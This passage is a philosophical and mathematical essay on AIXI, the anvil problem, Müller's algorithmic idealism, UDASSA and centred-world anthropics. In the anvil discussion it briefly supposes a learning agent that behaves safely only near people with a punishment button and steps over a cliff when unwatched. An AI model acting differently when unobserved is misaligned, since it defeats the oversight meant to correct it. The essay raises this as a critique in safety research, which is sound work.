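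That seems too strong. AIXI's environment programs can simulate billions of years of evolution on their working tapes before printing the first observation, and such a program can gain weight by predicting fossils, genomes and hospital infections. An account of the agent's origins can also gain weight through the bridge rule. If observations like the agent's occur in 1,000 places in a simulated world instead of one, 1,000 bridge rules fit the data instead of one. If these rules are equally long, their combined weight is 1,000 times that of a single rule, which favours theories in which eyes and brains evolve often over theories in which they appear once by luck.

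Part of the objection still stands, because a first-person hypothesis doesn't have to give the agent an origin. The program could start one minute before the first observation, with the robot already built. But it would then have to include a full description of the robot, which may well be longer than a description of the laws and starting conditions that eventually produce robots.

The remaining objection is that a simulation could present the agent's observations in an easily read form, which would shorten the bridge rule and give a lot of weight to hypotheses in which the agent is simulated. The bounded-loss result ensures that a true rival hypothesis will catch up in weight once its predictions differ from theirs, but by then the agent may have acted on wrong predictions.

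### The anvil problem

These objections belong to an older debate about naturalized induction, the problem of designing a reasoner that treats itself as part of the world it reasons about. Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group. AIXI is the standard example of a reasoner that doesn't treat itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Hutter himself is happy to call AIXI a dualist. Its rule for choosing actions stays fixed whatever happens in the environment.

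In online discussions in 2013 and 2014, critics imagined AIXI running on a robot that drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. All its hypotheses are about which observations come next, so it predicts what it will see after the anvil lands and has no hypothesis in which its observations end. The critics expected similar trouble with upgrades and brain damage. AIXI's hypotheses can describe effects on the agent only as observations, so they can't describe a drug that rewrites its memories directly.

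One AIXI specialist replied that there is no real difference between receiving no more observations and seeing black forever with the lowest possible reward. Seeing black forever is an ordinary computable environment, so AIXI already considers it. Any learner may drop the anvil before it learns the danger, and a parent noted that small children would do much the same if nobody stopped them. Others suggested giving the agent small punishments whenever it approached danger. Critics answered that the agent might learn only that people with a button punish it near cliffs, and then step over the edge when nobody was watching.

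Critics also argued that adding programs that halt to the hypotheses would not help, because a program that prints the data so far and then halts needs an extra instruction, so it will always be longer than one that continues. I don't think this is right in general. A program may simulate a robot and read the observations off its camera. When the anvil destroys the simulated camera, the program may have nothing left to read and stop printing without any extra instruction. A program that kept producing images would then need more bits. A commenter noted at the time that AIXI's standard hypotheses already include programs that run forever without printing anything more.

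In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) turned this into a formal account of death. Because some programs stop printing, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. If it gives 70% to one observation and 20% to the only other, the missing 10% is the probability that no observation comes, which they interpret as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They proved that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave, with zero reward forever. AIXI can therefore represent its own destruction without anyone programming a concept of death into it.

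Because death always counts as zero, shifting all the other rewards by the same amount can change what an agent does, though such a shift normally makes no difference. Suppose an agent already knows its environment. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, it avoids any action that leads to certain death, since almost anything else is worth more. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the same agent seeks death, because zero is now the best it can get.

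Martin and colleagues also proved that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls towards zero as it lives on, whatever the true risk. Suppose it starts with even odds between a safe world and one with a 1% chance of death at every tick. After surviving 100 ticks, it gives the risky world a probability of 27%, and after 1,000 ticks about 0.004%. This is a correct use of Bayes' rule, with survival as the evidence. Out of 100,000 such agents in the risky world, only about four would live long enough to become so confident. The estimate concerns only the agent's actual history. AIXI can still give a high probability to death after actions it has never taken, so it may avoid the anvil even if it believes that it will live forever.

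A harder problem is that AIXI cannot include itself in a hypothesis. Each of its hypotheses is an environment that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the right probabilities, and no computer can approximate AIXI in this way. As Meulemans and colleagues observe, a world that contains a second AIXI therefore lies outside the first one's hypotheses. The same is true of a world that contains the agent's own workings. AIXI can learn that anvils destroy robots, and perhaps that its camera is on a robot, but it has no exact model of the computation that chooses its actions.

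Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, applying the Solomonoff prior to the agent's actions and observations together, so the agent must predict both. They showed that even in a very simple environment, where each observation just repeats the agent's last action, some sequences of actions prevent the predictions from ever settling on the right answer. However, an adversary would have to choose those actions, and the agent itself might never do so. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this also holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

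Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older design, reflective AIXI. It gives the agent and its environments access to the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs with access to it will do. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds with agents like itself. The design still assumes unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how such an agent would think about improving itself.

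If the outside view is better, the bounded-loss result suggests that a first-person agent will eventually learn to imitate it. Kosoy and Appel reply that the constant in that bound is too large. An agent that looks for itself in a world needs a description of itself, so a first-person hypothesis that imitates this search has to contain the agent's source code. Unlike AIXI, a computable agent has finite source code, but they argue that this code must be long if the agent is highly intelligent, so such an agent gives the outside view little weight and needs a lot of data to adopt it. Conversely, an agent that starts from the outside view gives little weight to a sharp boundary between itself and the world.

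Kosoy was less certain in the interview. An agent with access to a computer might run a short version of its own code and use that to write the hypothesis, in which case it could discover the outside view by itself. Even then, she thought, anyone analysing the agent would have to take the outside view into account, because the agent's beliefs could be very different from what one would naively expect.

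## Can an external world be recovered from first-person hypotheses?

If an agent with first-person hypotheses can discover the outside view by itself, perhaps it never needed to start from a world. Müller (2019) develops an extreme version of this idea in *Law without law*, a paper on the foundations of physics. The probabilities in an ordinary simplicity prior are an agent's beliefs about a world that exists whatever the agent believes, but Müller treats them as a law of nature. In his theory, the chances of what an observer sees next are those that Solomonoff's method would predict from the observer's present state, and no underlying world fixes them. He then tries to prove that such an observer will still seem to live in an external world with simple laws.

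Müller is motivated by questions that physics leaves unanswered. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) imagines a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan and simulate their brain, and who asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor calls this a non-question, because the patient already knows that a body will die here and a computer will run there. Nobody else could settle it by experiment either, since the simulated person will report having woken up in any case. The patient is in the position of Lewis's gods. Müller thinks it absurd that nothing could be said about what the patient should expect.

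### The postulate

An observer state is a complete description of an observer's memory, conscious or not, and momentary observations, written as a finite string of 0s and 1s. One can picture a dump of everything functionally relevant in a brain. Every finite string counts as a state, so most states belong to nothing we would recognise as an observer. From state x, the observer moves to x0 or x1, gaining one bit. The chance that the new bit is a is

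P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x)

where P is the Solomonoff prior, rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to one. Müller insists that these are chances and not beliefs. An insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of moving to a state of falling, even if it is too stupid to believe anything.

P depends on the choice of universal machine, the computer whose programs measure description length. Müller allows any choice, as long as it stays fixed, and counts a result as a prediction of the theory only if it is the same for every machine.

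### How a world appears

His first result is that regularities tend to last. If a program can check a property of states in finite time, and the property can always continue to hold and has held at every step so far, then the chance that it fails at the next step approaches zero as the number of steps grows. For an observer who has seen n 1s and nothing else, the chance that a 0 comes next is of the order of 1/n for most n.

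The main theorem concerns whole systems of laws. Let μ be any computable rule that gives probabilities to the observer's bits, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then the observer's actual chances converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)).

The proof applies Solomonoff's result to data drawn from the Solomonoff mixture itself. In the original result, the data come from an unknown process μ, and the mixture's predictions converge to those of μ on a set of sequences that has probability one under μ. Since μ is one term in the mixture, with weight 2^(−K(μ)), the mixture gives any set of sequences at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability μ gives it. The set on which the predictions converge therefore has probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under the mixture.

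After convergence, the observer can predict well by imagining the computation that generates μ. This computation starts from a short program and runs by fixed rules, with some random input, and it contains much besides the observer's state. Müller argues that the observer would call it the external world and call its simple starting point the Big Bang. The observations need not be simple, since even a short program for a fair coin produces a long record of tosses that cannot be compressed.

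In the ring of 1,024 cells, the rule took 8 bits and the cell another 10. If those figures hold for the chosen machine, the history seen from cell 300 has a probability of at least 1 in 262,144. The bridge rule still adds to the description length, since K(μ) covers the observer's place in the world as well as the laws. With a single travelling black spot, however, each of the 1,024 cells has a different history, so the total probability of being somewhere in this ring is at least 1/256, the weight of the rule alone.

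Müller's theorem gives each world a separate minimum probability, and these minimums may add up to much less than one, so it doesn't establish his claim that observers will see a simple, law-governed world "with high probability". Müller doesn't know whether the chances converge to some computable rule with total probability one, but he assumes that they do for the rest of the paper. The minimums also depend on the choice of universal machine, since the shortest program for the ring may be one bit long on one machine and a thousand bits long on another. Two results hold for all machines, and they are remarkable for an argument that doesn't start from a world: every computable world has some chance of appearing, and a regularity will probably continue once it has held for long enough.

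### Two descriptions of Bob

Suppose Alice lives in such a world and meets Bob. The laws of her world, applied to the matter in Bob's brain, give probabilities for what he will see next. The postulate, applied to Bob's state, also gives probabilities for what he will see next, and nothing so far guarantees that the two sets of probabilities agree. Alice might be nearly certain to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, even though, according to the postulate, an observer in Bob's state would probably see something else.

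Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge under two conditions. A computable rule must pick out Bob's state from the computation that is Alice's world, and that state must keep growing forever, one bit at a time, so Bob never dies and forgets nothing. With probability one according to the laws of Alice's world, the gap between the two sets of probabilities then shrinks to zero as Bob's record lengthens. This is Solomonoff's original result applied to data from Alice's world. By the bounded-loss result, the total extra loss from predicting Bob by the postulate, over his whole life, is at most the number of bits in Alice's laws and the rule for finding him.

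No human meets these conditions. Müller expects the result to hold approximately for people who forget things, but he has not proved it. Even where the theorem applies, it equates only probabilities, so Alice and Bob share a world's statistics but not necessarily its outcomes. If Alice sees Bob toss a fair coin and get heads, both descriptions gave heads a probability of one half, but the postulate does not require an observer who was in Bob's state to see heads too.

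In other cases, even the first-person and third-person probabilities differ. Müller imagines a computer simulating a world whose inhabitant, Charlie, has memories rich enough for her to work out its laws by induction. The person running the simulation puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The Charlie on the screen will now probably be astonished. But her state just before she notices the rabbit is the same as it would have been without it, and the postulate depends only on that state, so her most probable first-person future is an ordinary day. Müller calls the figure on the screen a probabilistic changeling, which is no less conscious than Charlie was but is a very unlikely continuation of her. The two probabilities can also differ for an observer whose state is too simple to imply the laws of the world around it.

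### Boltzmann brains, copies and simulations

In some cosmological models, Boltzmann brains far outnumber ordinary observers. These are short-lived observers with false memories, formed by random fluctuations. Suppose an ordinary brain and many Boltzmann brains all encode your present state. On the usual view, you are one of these brains and don't know which. Müller considers this a category mistake, because you are the state they all encode, and that state has only one set of chances for what comes next. The ordinary brain will go on to see a normal night sky, while a typical Boltzmann brain will see high-temperature radiation, if it survives at all. The postulate's chances cannot match both futures. Müller argues that they match the ordinary brain's, because induction extends the regularities in your memory. On his view, the Boltzmann brains are therefore the changelings, and you should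 expect a normal night sky however many of them there are.

Müller's conclusion holds mainly because the record of past observations is long. Suppose the next image has 1,000 bits. Once noise has begun, each random image has a chance of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, so the chance of seeing any of them is the chance that noise begins now. A program that starts the noise now must include the number of bits seen so far. If that number is 10¹⁵, writing it down takes about 50 bits, so the chance is roughly one in 10¹⁵, up to a factor that depends on the machine. It follows that our failure to see such radiation is no evidence against a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains, though cosmologists would like to use it as such.

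Müller treats duplication the same way. Suppose the company makes 1,000 copies of the patient, of which 999 wake in identical white rooms and one wakes in a garden. Counting copies gives the white room a probability of 99.9%. Under the postulate, the 999 copies are a single next state, and its probability depends on how much information it takes to reach that state from the present one. Müller also doubts that counting could work in general. If there were infinitely many copies, each slightly less like the patient than the one before, it would be unclear which ones to count.

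He advises the patient that waking in the simulation is likely only if the simulated world is simple, so a paradise tailored to the patient's wishes "will probably not do the job". The patient may not have needed to pay anyway, since a simple world exists mathematically whether or not the company simulates it. By the same reasoning, switching off a simulation that receives nothing from outside doesn't end its inhabitants' experiences. Even if simulated people far outnumber others, nobody should expect the Moon to turn into the face of a laughing programmer, because induction makes such an intrusion improbable.

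Anyone who believed this would have one less reason to keep a closed simulation running. A belief with that consequence needs strong support, but the support is weakest in this case, because Müller's theorems are about strings that grow without end and a duplication happens once. Müller acknowledges that, for a single step from a given state, one can choose a universal machine that gives the next bit almost any probability. The odds for the white rooms and the garden therefore depend on the choice of machine.

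Müller replies that nature may not contain enough structure to fix the numbers. Physicists once expected a theory to predict where each photon goes, and with quantum theory they came to accept probabilities. He asks them to accept a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution. His position is coherent, but quantum probabilities can be measured as frequencies in experiments that anyone can repeat, while no one can pool the results of private duplications. The patient gets a usable answer only if one future is so much simpler than the other that no reasonable choice of machine would reverse their order, and it is unclear what makes a machine reasonable.

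### Does everyone become a centre?

Rischel's charge of solipsism against AIXI doesn't carry over directly to Müller's theory, because Müller's postulate applies the same law to every string. The theory therefore satisfies the demand for impartial laws, at least at the level of the postulate. The demand for equal odds has nothing to apply to, because you don't occupy one of several matching positions. The demand for typicality fails, because the theory has no fact about how many observers there are, and the number of each kind makes no difference.

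An asymmetry remains within each observer's world. Alice's world is defined as the one that fits her own chances, so Bob can be a changeling in it but she cannot. In Bob's world the roles are reversed. The theory treats observers alike by giving each one a world centred on that observer, and these worlds merge only to the extent that the convergence theorem applies. This seems to move the violation of the Copernican principle into the individual worlds more than remove it.

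The postulate also doesn't explain why the laws we find are impartial. The main theorem favours simple laws, and a law that singles out the observer can be simple. Such a law can refer to one of Müller's observers as briefly as the ring's agent could call its own cell "here", because the observer's states are the program's output. The absence of a favoured place in physics is therefore as much of a coincidence on his postulate as it was for AIXI.

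### Tests

Laboratory experiments cannot favour Müller's theory over ordinary physics. If some algorithm can compute the probabilities of every experiment's outcomes, Solomonoff induction will learn them, and the theory's predictions will agree with those of physics. Müller counts it as a success that his theory predicts simple laws, which physics merely assumes. But a third-person simplicity prior over whole worlds also predicts simple laws, so this success doesn't show that the first-person view is more fundamental.

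In the questions and answers added to an updated version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller describes ways the theory could fail. It might predict only classical statistics, which would conflict with quantum experiments. He has a theorem that suggests otherwise, but he calls it preliminary because it rests on too many assumptions. Or the theory might predict large fluctuations in the laws of nature, which we don't observe.

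The second danger looks serious. Covering the camera made a first-person agent doubt physics, and under Müller's postulate such doubts become real chances that physical laws will fail. With the ring's figures, after ten black ticks in a row there would be a 6% chance that the law had actually changed. The size of the effect depends on the machine, so nobody can say how many such changes we should have noticed by now. This makes the theory hard to refute, which is a weakness.

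Private tests of the theory are still possible, and dying would be one. Müller says that in some versions of his theory, dying would be more like falling out of the universe than like permanent unconsciousness. He makes no definite claim about this because his current model cannot represent an observer who loses information. He also concedes that a person who ran this test might forget what they were testing before it was over.

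### Centred evidence in a shared world

Treating first-person claims as basic does not require giving up the external world. Schwarz, in *The tyranny of the objective*, keeps Lewis's centred worlds and objects only to treating uncentred claims as basic. Someone who learns that it is raining also learns that it rains somewhere in the history of the world, but the second belief is unusual and derived from the first. Many philosophers instead start with probabilities for objective claims and add special rules for self-location.

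Schwarz shows what can go wrong with an argument by Yoaav Isaacs, John Hawthorne and Jeffrey Sanford Russell that our evidence supports many universes. In his simplified version, there are either one or two universes. Each has, say, an independent 20% chance of being inhabited, and an inhabited universe has one observer. The chance that exactly one universe is inhabited is 20% if there is one universe, and 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% if there are two. An extra empty universe seems to make no difference to what the observer sees, so the evidence appears to favour two universes.

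Schwarz replies that a prior over centres must either include empty universes as places where one might be or leave them out. If it leaves them out, then given a single universe, the prior probability that it is inhabited is 100%, not 20%. If it includes them, an extra empty universe matters because it takes up some of the prior. If one is equally likely to be in either of two universes, the chance of being in an inhabited one is half of the 32% chance that exactly one is inhabited, plus the 4% chance that both are. The total is 20%, the same as with one universe, so the evidence favours neither hypothesis. Schwarz doesn't think that centred priors solve such puzzles by themselves, but his example shows that the objective starting point can depend on an unstated choice about whether to include empty universes.

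The centred view has its own problems. Beliefs about one's position go out of date, so "it is Sunday" has to become "it is Monday", and Schwarz accepts that the standard Bayesian rule for updating cannot handle this. He and Chris Meacham arrived at the same replacement rule. Müller avoids the problem by making every state contain its whole history, which is also why his observers cannot forget.

A further difficulty is that the senses and the agent can have different centres. In *Integrating centred information*, Schwarz (2026) considers a pencil held in front of his face. His visual system conveys that there is a pencil about 5 cm ahead, but he comes to believe that it is about 5 cm in front of his eyes. He then imagines that his eyes have been moved to different places and connected to him by radio, so that one sends a picture of a red wall and the other a picture of a snowy mountain. He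 cannot accept both as descriptions of what lies ahead of him. He suggests giving the agent's map of the world a separate "you are here" marker for each organ, or keeping one marker and labelling each signal with the organ it came from. The agent could then learn that a red wall is ahead of organ A. To work out whether it will walk into the wall, it also needs to know where organ A is relative to its feet.

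## Describing the world from outside and adding the agent's location

A third-person hypothesis describes organ A, the feet and the wall as parts of one world from the start. But it doesn't specify where the agent is, so on its own it doesn't predict anyone's observations. A two-part hypothesis adds the agent's location. The first part is a program that computes the whole world. The second is a program that takes this world as input, finds the agent in it and prints the agent's observations. This second program is the bridge rule for an agent that only watches. Under a simplicity prior, each bit of either program lowers the hypothesis's probability.

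### Theories too large to use

Hutter (2009) adopted this form in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* because he was worried about large worlds. Suppose we write out the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), without end. The resulting string contains every finite string of bits, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A very short program prints the whole string. As a theory of everything, this program is true, but it makes no predictions unless we add our location in the string, which takes about as many bits to specify as the record itself.

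Hutter therefore counts both parts. Among the pairs of programs that reproduce everything an observer has seen so far, he selects the pair with the smallest value of

Length(q) + Length(s)

where q computes the world and s extracts the observations. The string of whole numbers has a tiny q and a gigantic s, so it loses to ordinary physics. The same sum applies to the old dispute about the Earth's motion. An Earth-centred model describes the planets more or less as astronomers see them, so its s is simple. A Sun-centred model needs an s that converts its positions into what we see from a moving planet. If the two models fit equally well, the Sun-centred one is better only if it saves more bits in q than the conversion adds to s.

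To estimate how many bits it takes to locate one person, Hutter numbers the stars in order of birth. If about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, 75 bits pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 more pick out one of seven billion people, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a straightforward program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes and the shortest one perhaps a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. On these figures the location takes far fewer bits than the laws, whereas Kosoy and Appel suspected that the bridge rule takes more. The two estimates don't quite conflict, because Hutter's 111 bits only number the stars, planets and people. The program must also recognise these things in the raw output of physics and turn the state of a brain or camera into observations, and Hutter doesn't estimate how many bits that would take.

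Information can be moved from the description of the world, q, to the description of the location, s. Hutter describes a short program that runs every computable universe side by side. If q is this program, then s has to specify which universe is ours, so s contains all of our physics, and the total length grows by only a constant. Hutter adds that a non-trivial q in the best pair might count as evidence that an objective world exists. That evidence looks weak, because moving the physics from q to s adds so little length.

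### UDASSA

In the late 1990s the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed a similar idea on an internet mailing list about theories on which everything possible exists. Counting had been a problem there too. The programmer Hal Finney (1999) wrote to the list that a trivial counting program eventually creates every pattern, including one identical to your mind, so perhaps you are the product of such a program. Finney credited Dai with a way around this. In the theory that grew out of Dai's idea, a pattern gets weight only from programs whose output is that pattern, so a counting program would need extra instructions for which number to print. For a mind, those instructions would be about as long as a direct description of the mind.

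Dai thought of the weights more as an explanation than as a source of predictions. A reply on the list quotes his comparison with a card game. Once you have seen your hand, the odds of the deal don't help you play, but they help explain why you hold those cards. Similarly, a larger weight might explain why you are a human and not an alien.

*UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005) gave the fullest early statement of the theory, now usually called UDASSA. UD stands for the universal distribution, which is the Solomonoff prior applied to patterns of any kind. Finney took such patterns to be all that exists. ASSA stands for the absolute self-selection assumption, which says that you should think of your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. His *Summary of UDASSA* defines an observer-moment as a slice of experience too short to contain any perceptible change. Finney held that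 you are more likely to be a pattern with a higher weight under the universal distribution.

Finney strongly suspected that observers like us get most of their weight from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects an observer in it. He noticed that his principle seems to suggest that you might be a table or the number 3, and answered that we need to consider only patterns similar to ourselves in nature and complexity. This restriction brings back a reference class, with the usual question of how wide it should be.

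Paul Christiano arrived at the same idea independently in 2011, according to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki. He proposed applying the simplicity prior directly to your experiences, in contrast to the usual procedure of weighting universes by simplicity and then counting the beings in each one who have those experiences. The difference matters most in an infinite universe, where the count may be infinite, but weights that shrink as the descriptions of locations get longer can still have a finite sum.

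### Counting cells in the ring

In the ring of 1,024 cells, a rule takes 8 bits and a plain binary number for the cell takes 10. Since every cell's number has the same length, the cells have equal odds. If k cells show exactly what the agent has seen, the rule's weight after the evidence, before rescaling, is

k × 2⁻⁸ × 2⁻¹⁰ = k × 2⁻¹⁸

Suppose again that only cell 0 starts black. Under the copying rule from before, the black spot travels round the ring, while under the fixed rule no cell ever changes. The agent sees only white.

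| Whites seen | Cells that fit the copying rule | Cells that fit the fixed rule | Odds in favour of the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 924 | 1,023 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 1,023 | 43 to 1 |
| 1,024 | 0 | 1,023 | certain |

A first-person agent can do the same calculation without mentioning worlds. Its hypotheses are programs such as "print the history of cell 300 under the copying rule", each 18 bits long. Of the 1,024 programs for a given rule, k fit the data, and their total weight is k × 2⁻¹⁸. At every tick, the two agents therefore give the same probability to every future observation.

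The equality depends on setting the odds over cells before looking at the data. An agent could instead check only whether some cell in the ring shows the data, then divide the rule's weight among the cells that do. After 1,000 whites, the two rules would still have equal weight, because 24 cells fit the copying rule and one is enough for it to keep its full weight. The agent would be ignoring that most observers under the copying rule would have seen black by then.

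Joining two copies of the ring into one ring of 2,048 cells, with the starting pattern repeated, doubles the number of cells that show the agent's data. Naming a cell now takes 11 bits, so the weight is 2k × 2⁻⁸ × 2⁻¹¹, which is k × 2⁻¹⁸ again. For a ring of N cells with k matching cells, where N is a power of two, the weight is 2⁻⁸ × k/N. The weight therefore depends on the density of matching cells, not on their number alone. Unlike the presumptuous philosopher in a well-known thought experiment, an agent that reasons this way doesn't favour a theory merely because it describes a larger universe with more copies of the agent. If the added half contains no matching cells, the weight falls by half. The same thing happened with Schwarz's extra empty universe once he counted empty universes as places where one might be.

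Finney claimed that even exact copies count, because each adds to the weight of the pattern. In the ring, this is true if copies are added to a space of fixed size, but false if the space grows with them. Dai (2019), in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, reposted a 2007 thought experiment that depends on this distinction. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you guess the result. Dai took the absolute self-selection assumption to imply a probability of 0.91 that the die landed on 0, because that outcome contains 91 of the 100 copies across all ten possible outcomes.

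A commenter replied that the universal distribution gives 0.1, because specifying one of the copies takes about 6.5 (log₂ 90) extra bits. Each answer is correct under a different location code. If the code numbers the places in a world of fixed size, 91 copies fill 91 places and the answer is 0.91. If it first locates the scientist's experiment and then numbers the copies there, the copies share the weight that a single copy would have had, and the answer is 0.1. Rice's page on UDASSA describes the same ambiguity in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice, with no memory of the first waking, if it lands tails. Heads has probability 1/3 if all three wakings have equally long descriptions, and 1/2 if telling the two tails wakings apart takes an extra bit.

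Some differences between the viewpoints remain despite the equality. It holds only if both agents choose from the same rules and cells, but a first-person language also contains short programs that don't split into a rule and a cell, including the exceptions that made an agent fear a covered camera. A two-part prior keeps such exceptions improbable only if the world program cannot use the location. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined UDASSA at length in 2021, doubts that the shortest programs divide so cleanly. For example, a program might save bits by reusing the text of its physics as the observer's coordinates.

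The equality also covers only the agent's own observations. An agent at cell 300 may care whether cell 700 is black at tick 5,000, though it will never see that cell. A third-person hypothesis specifies the cell's color directly. A first-person program may compute the color while producing its output, but the prior is over outputs, so a program that produced the same output without computing cell 700 would work just as well.

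### Simplicity against equal odds

The cells had equal odds because their names were all ten digits long. But a universal computer accepts any program that names a cell, and some cells have shorter names. For example, the first bit of a code could select either the plain ten digits or a format that uses fewer bits for smaller numbers. The second format uses one bit for cell 0, three for cells 1 and 2, five for cells 3 to 6, and so on up to 21 for cell 1,023. In the ring of alternating colours, an agent that knows it is at one of the 512 even-numbered cells would then have these odds.

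| Cell | Equal odds | Odds under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 678 | 0.2% | 0.08% |

The rule treats all cells alike and the agent cannot tell the 512 cells apart, yet the agent is 512 times as confident of being at cell 0 as at cell 678. This violates equal odds, since cell 0 is special only in that the numbering starts there. In a real universe, the agent would favour places near something easy to describe, such as the centre of a symmetrical world.

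Most cells lose little. Cell 678 keeps two-fifths of its equal share, because the plain code is always available for one extra bit. LessWrong's *UDASSA* says a property of this kind makes the method universal, because the bound on how far the method's odds can differ from those of any rival sampling assumption depends only on the rival's complexity. But the bound only sets a minimum, so the simplest positions can still receive far more than their equal share.

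Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a bet. He uses a machine whose programs consist of 0s, 1s and an end marker, all equally likely, so each extra digit divides a program's weight by three. You wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other waking, and you care only about your present self. If the program locates you by room number, room 1 takes one binary digit and room 2 takes two, so you are 75% confident that you are in room 1. Someone offers you a bet that wins $30 if you are in room 1 and loses $70 if you are in room 2. By your odds, the bet is worth $5 on average, so you accept it on both wakings, and your two selves lose a total of $40. Carlsmith uses the term "soul magnetism" for the supposed tendency to be someone who is easy to describe, and he finds nothing in the people themselves that could explain it.

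Dai (1999), however, pointed out on the mailing list that nobody can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, because the probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity. On an infinite line of cells, some positions must therefore get more probability than others, and favoring shorter names is at least a definite way to choose them. Carlsmith counts this as the strongest reason to put up with soul magnetism. Favoring shorter names also limits how much a theory can gain by adding observers, since those with very long names add almost nothing, and it may reduce the weight of Boltzmann brains if their locations are harder to describe than ours.

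But this argument doesn't justify unequal odds in a finite ring, where averaging over all 1,024 places the numbering could have started gives every cell the same weight. No such average exists for an infinite line, because it would need equal odds over infinitely many starting places. Carlsmith dislikes the idea of using equal odds in finite worlds and unequal odds in infinite ones, because you would have to know which kind of world you were in before you could compare two rooms, which is awkward but seems better than betting on room 1.

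Hutter offers a different defence, which derives the preference for simplicity from equal odds. Suppose every program of up to L bits is equally likely to be the one that generates our universe. If a program of l bits works, it still works with any filler added after its end, so about 2^(L−l) of the programs do the same thing, and their combined probability is proportional to 2⁻ˡ. Hutter calls the premise universal self-sampling and applies it to locations as well, whether or not they hold observers, though his proof covers only observers who see their whole universe. He thinks the premise is reasonable for someone who knows only that the universe is computable. But the agent in the ring also knows that 512 cells look exactly alike, and equal odds over programs give those cells unequal odds. Since the Copernican principle concerns the agent's position, it seems better to read it as requiring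 equal odds over the cells.

The choice of machine is a problem here, as it was for Müller's odds. *Computability of consciousness*, a March 1999 message in the same debate, points out that one could "cook the books" by choosing a machine on which a couch maps very simply to Einstein's brain. Dai also complained, in the 2007 arguments that he reposted, that he saw no reason to single out one universal machine and had no idea what such a reason would look like.

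Nobody can work out the shortest location program for a real person on any of these machines. Carlsmith imagines ten people in rooms with prime numbers on the doors, wearing larger and larger hats, some with pigeons singing Britney Spears songs. Any of these details might give the shortest way to locate one of them. He considers the reply that someone who doesn't know which detail matters should consider themselves equally likely to be any of the ten. This would preserve ordinary behaviour in finite cases, but the equal odds would then come from ignorance, and the universal distribution would contribute nothing.

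### Coordinates and searches

Many of these disagreements are about how the second program finds the agent. It can use coordinates, like the number of a cell, or it can search the world for something that fits a description. Hutter uses 111 bits to number the results of a search, and he notes that coordinates in space and time would take more bits.

If a description of d bits fits m things in the world, picking out one of them takes another log₂ m bits. If k of the m things have the agent's data, their combined weight is 2⁻ᵈ × k/m. Locating them by coordinates in a world of N places would give them a combined weight of k/N. Picking out a thing by description takes fewer bits than using coordinates when d + log₂ m is less than log₂ N.

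The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸³ litres, so picking out one litre, roughly the volume of a human brain, takes about 280 bits. Picking out one second of the universe's history takes another 59. Coordinates therefore take about 340 bits, which is 230 more than Hutter's index. To be shorter than coordinates, a search would have to define stars, planets and people in terms of physics within those 230 bits, or about 29 characters of ordinary text. That looks impossible, unless the program that reads a brain's observations can also recognise brains. For one person in a universe of this size, coordinates may well be the shorter method.

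Coordinates have odd consequences, however. Rice's page notes that a person nearer to a natural starting point for measurement takes fewer bits to locate and so has more weight, and that this weight would change as they walked around. Christiano considered a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of you and could split down the middle into two computers, each one atom thick. Coordinates can point to either layer of the thick computer, so it has twice the weight of a thin one, and the total weight stays the same when it splits. Christiano liked this result because nobody has to decide when during the split a second person appears.

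Dai found the result counterintuitive. He asked whether, if you were running on the thick computer, you would really be indifferent between moving to a thin one and tossing a coin that decides whether to shut you down. Both options halve your weight, but only the coin toss could end your life. Another commenter suggested that the second program could find the computer once and then follow it through time. Such a program barely changes when the computer loses a layer, so thinning hardly reduces the weight. A real split divides the weight, because the program then needs another bit to specify which half to follow.

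Carlsmith raises the more basic problem that nearly all coordinates point to places without an observer. If the program picks a place at random and prints what it finds, it will usually print facts about empty space or a stray particle, and it is unclear why you should find yourself to be an observer instead of a quark. A program that aims at observers has to contain a definition of one, which makes it much longer. Carlsmith concedes that rival theories don't explain why you are an observer either. The places without observers don't distort comparisons between hypotheses, since your data rule them out along with every other location that doesn't fit. But because there are so many of them, the theory gave a very low probability to observations like yours before the data came in.

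### What to expect next

Dai's main objection to Christiano's version in 2011 was that it gives odds over observer-moments but no expectation about your own future. Suppose someone copies you at time 0, and then copies the copy at time 1. At time 2, three people remember being you. UDASSA gives each of their observer-moments a weight, but it has no rule for linking these moments to your present one, so it doesn't determine whether you should expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3. Dai thought the consistent position would be that nobody remains or becomes anyone, and that you just use the weights to make choices. By then he had abandoned UDASSA for a decision theory that doesn't need such expectations.

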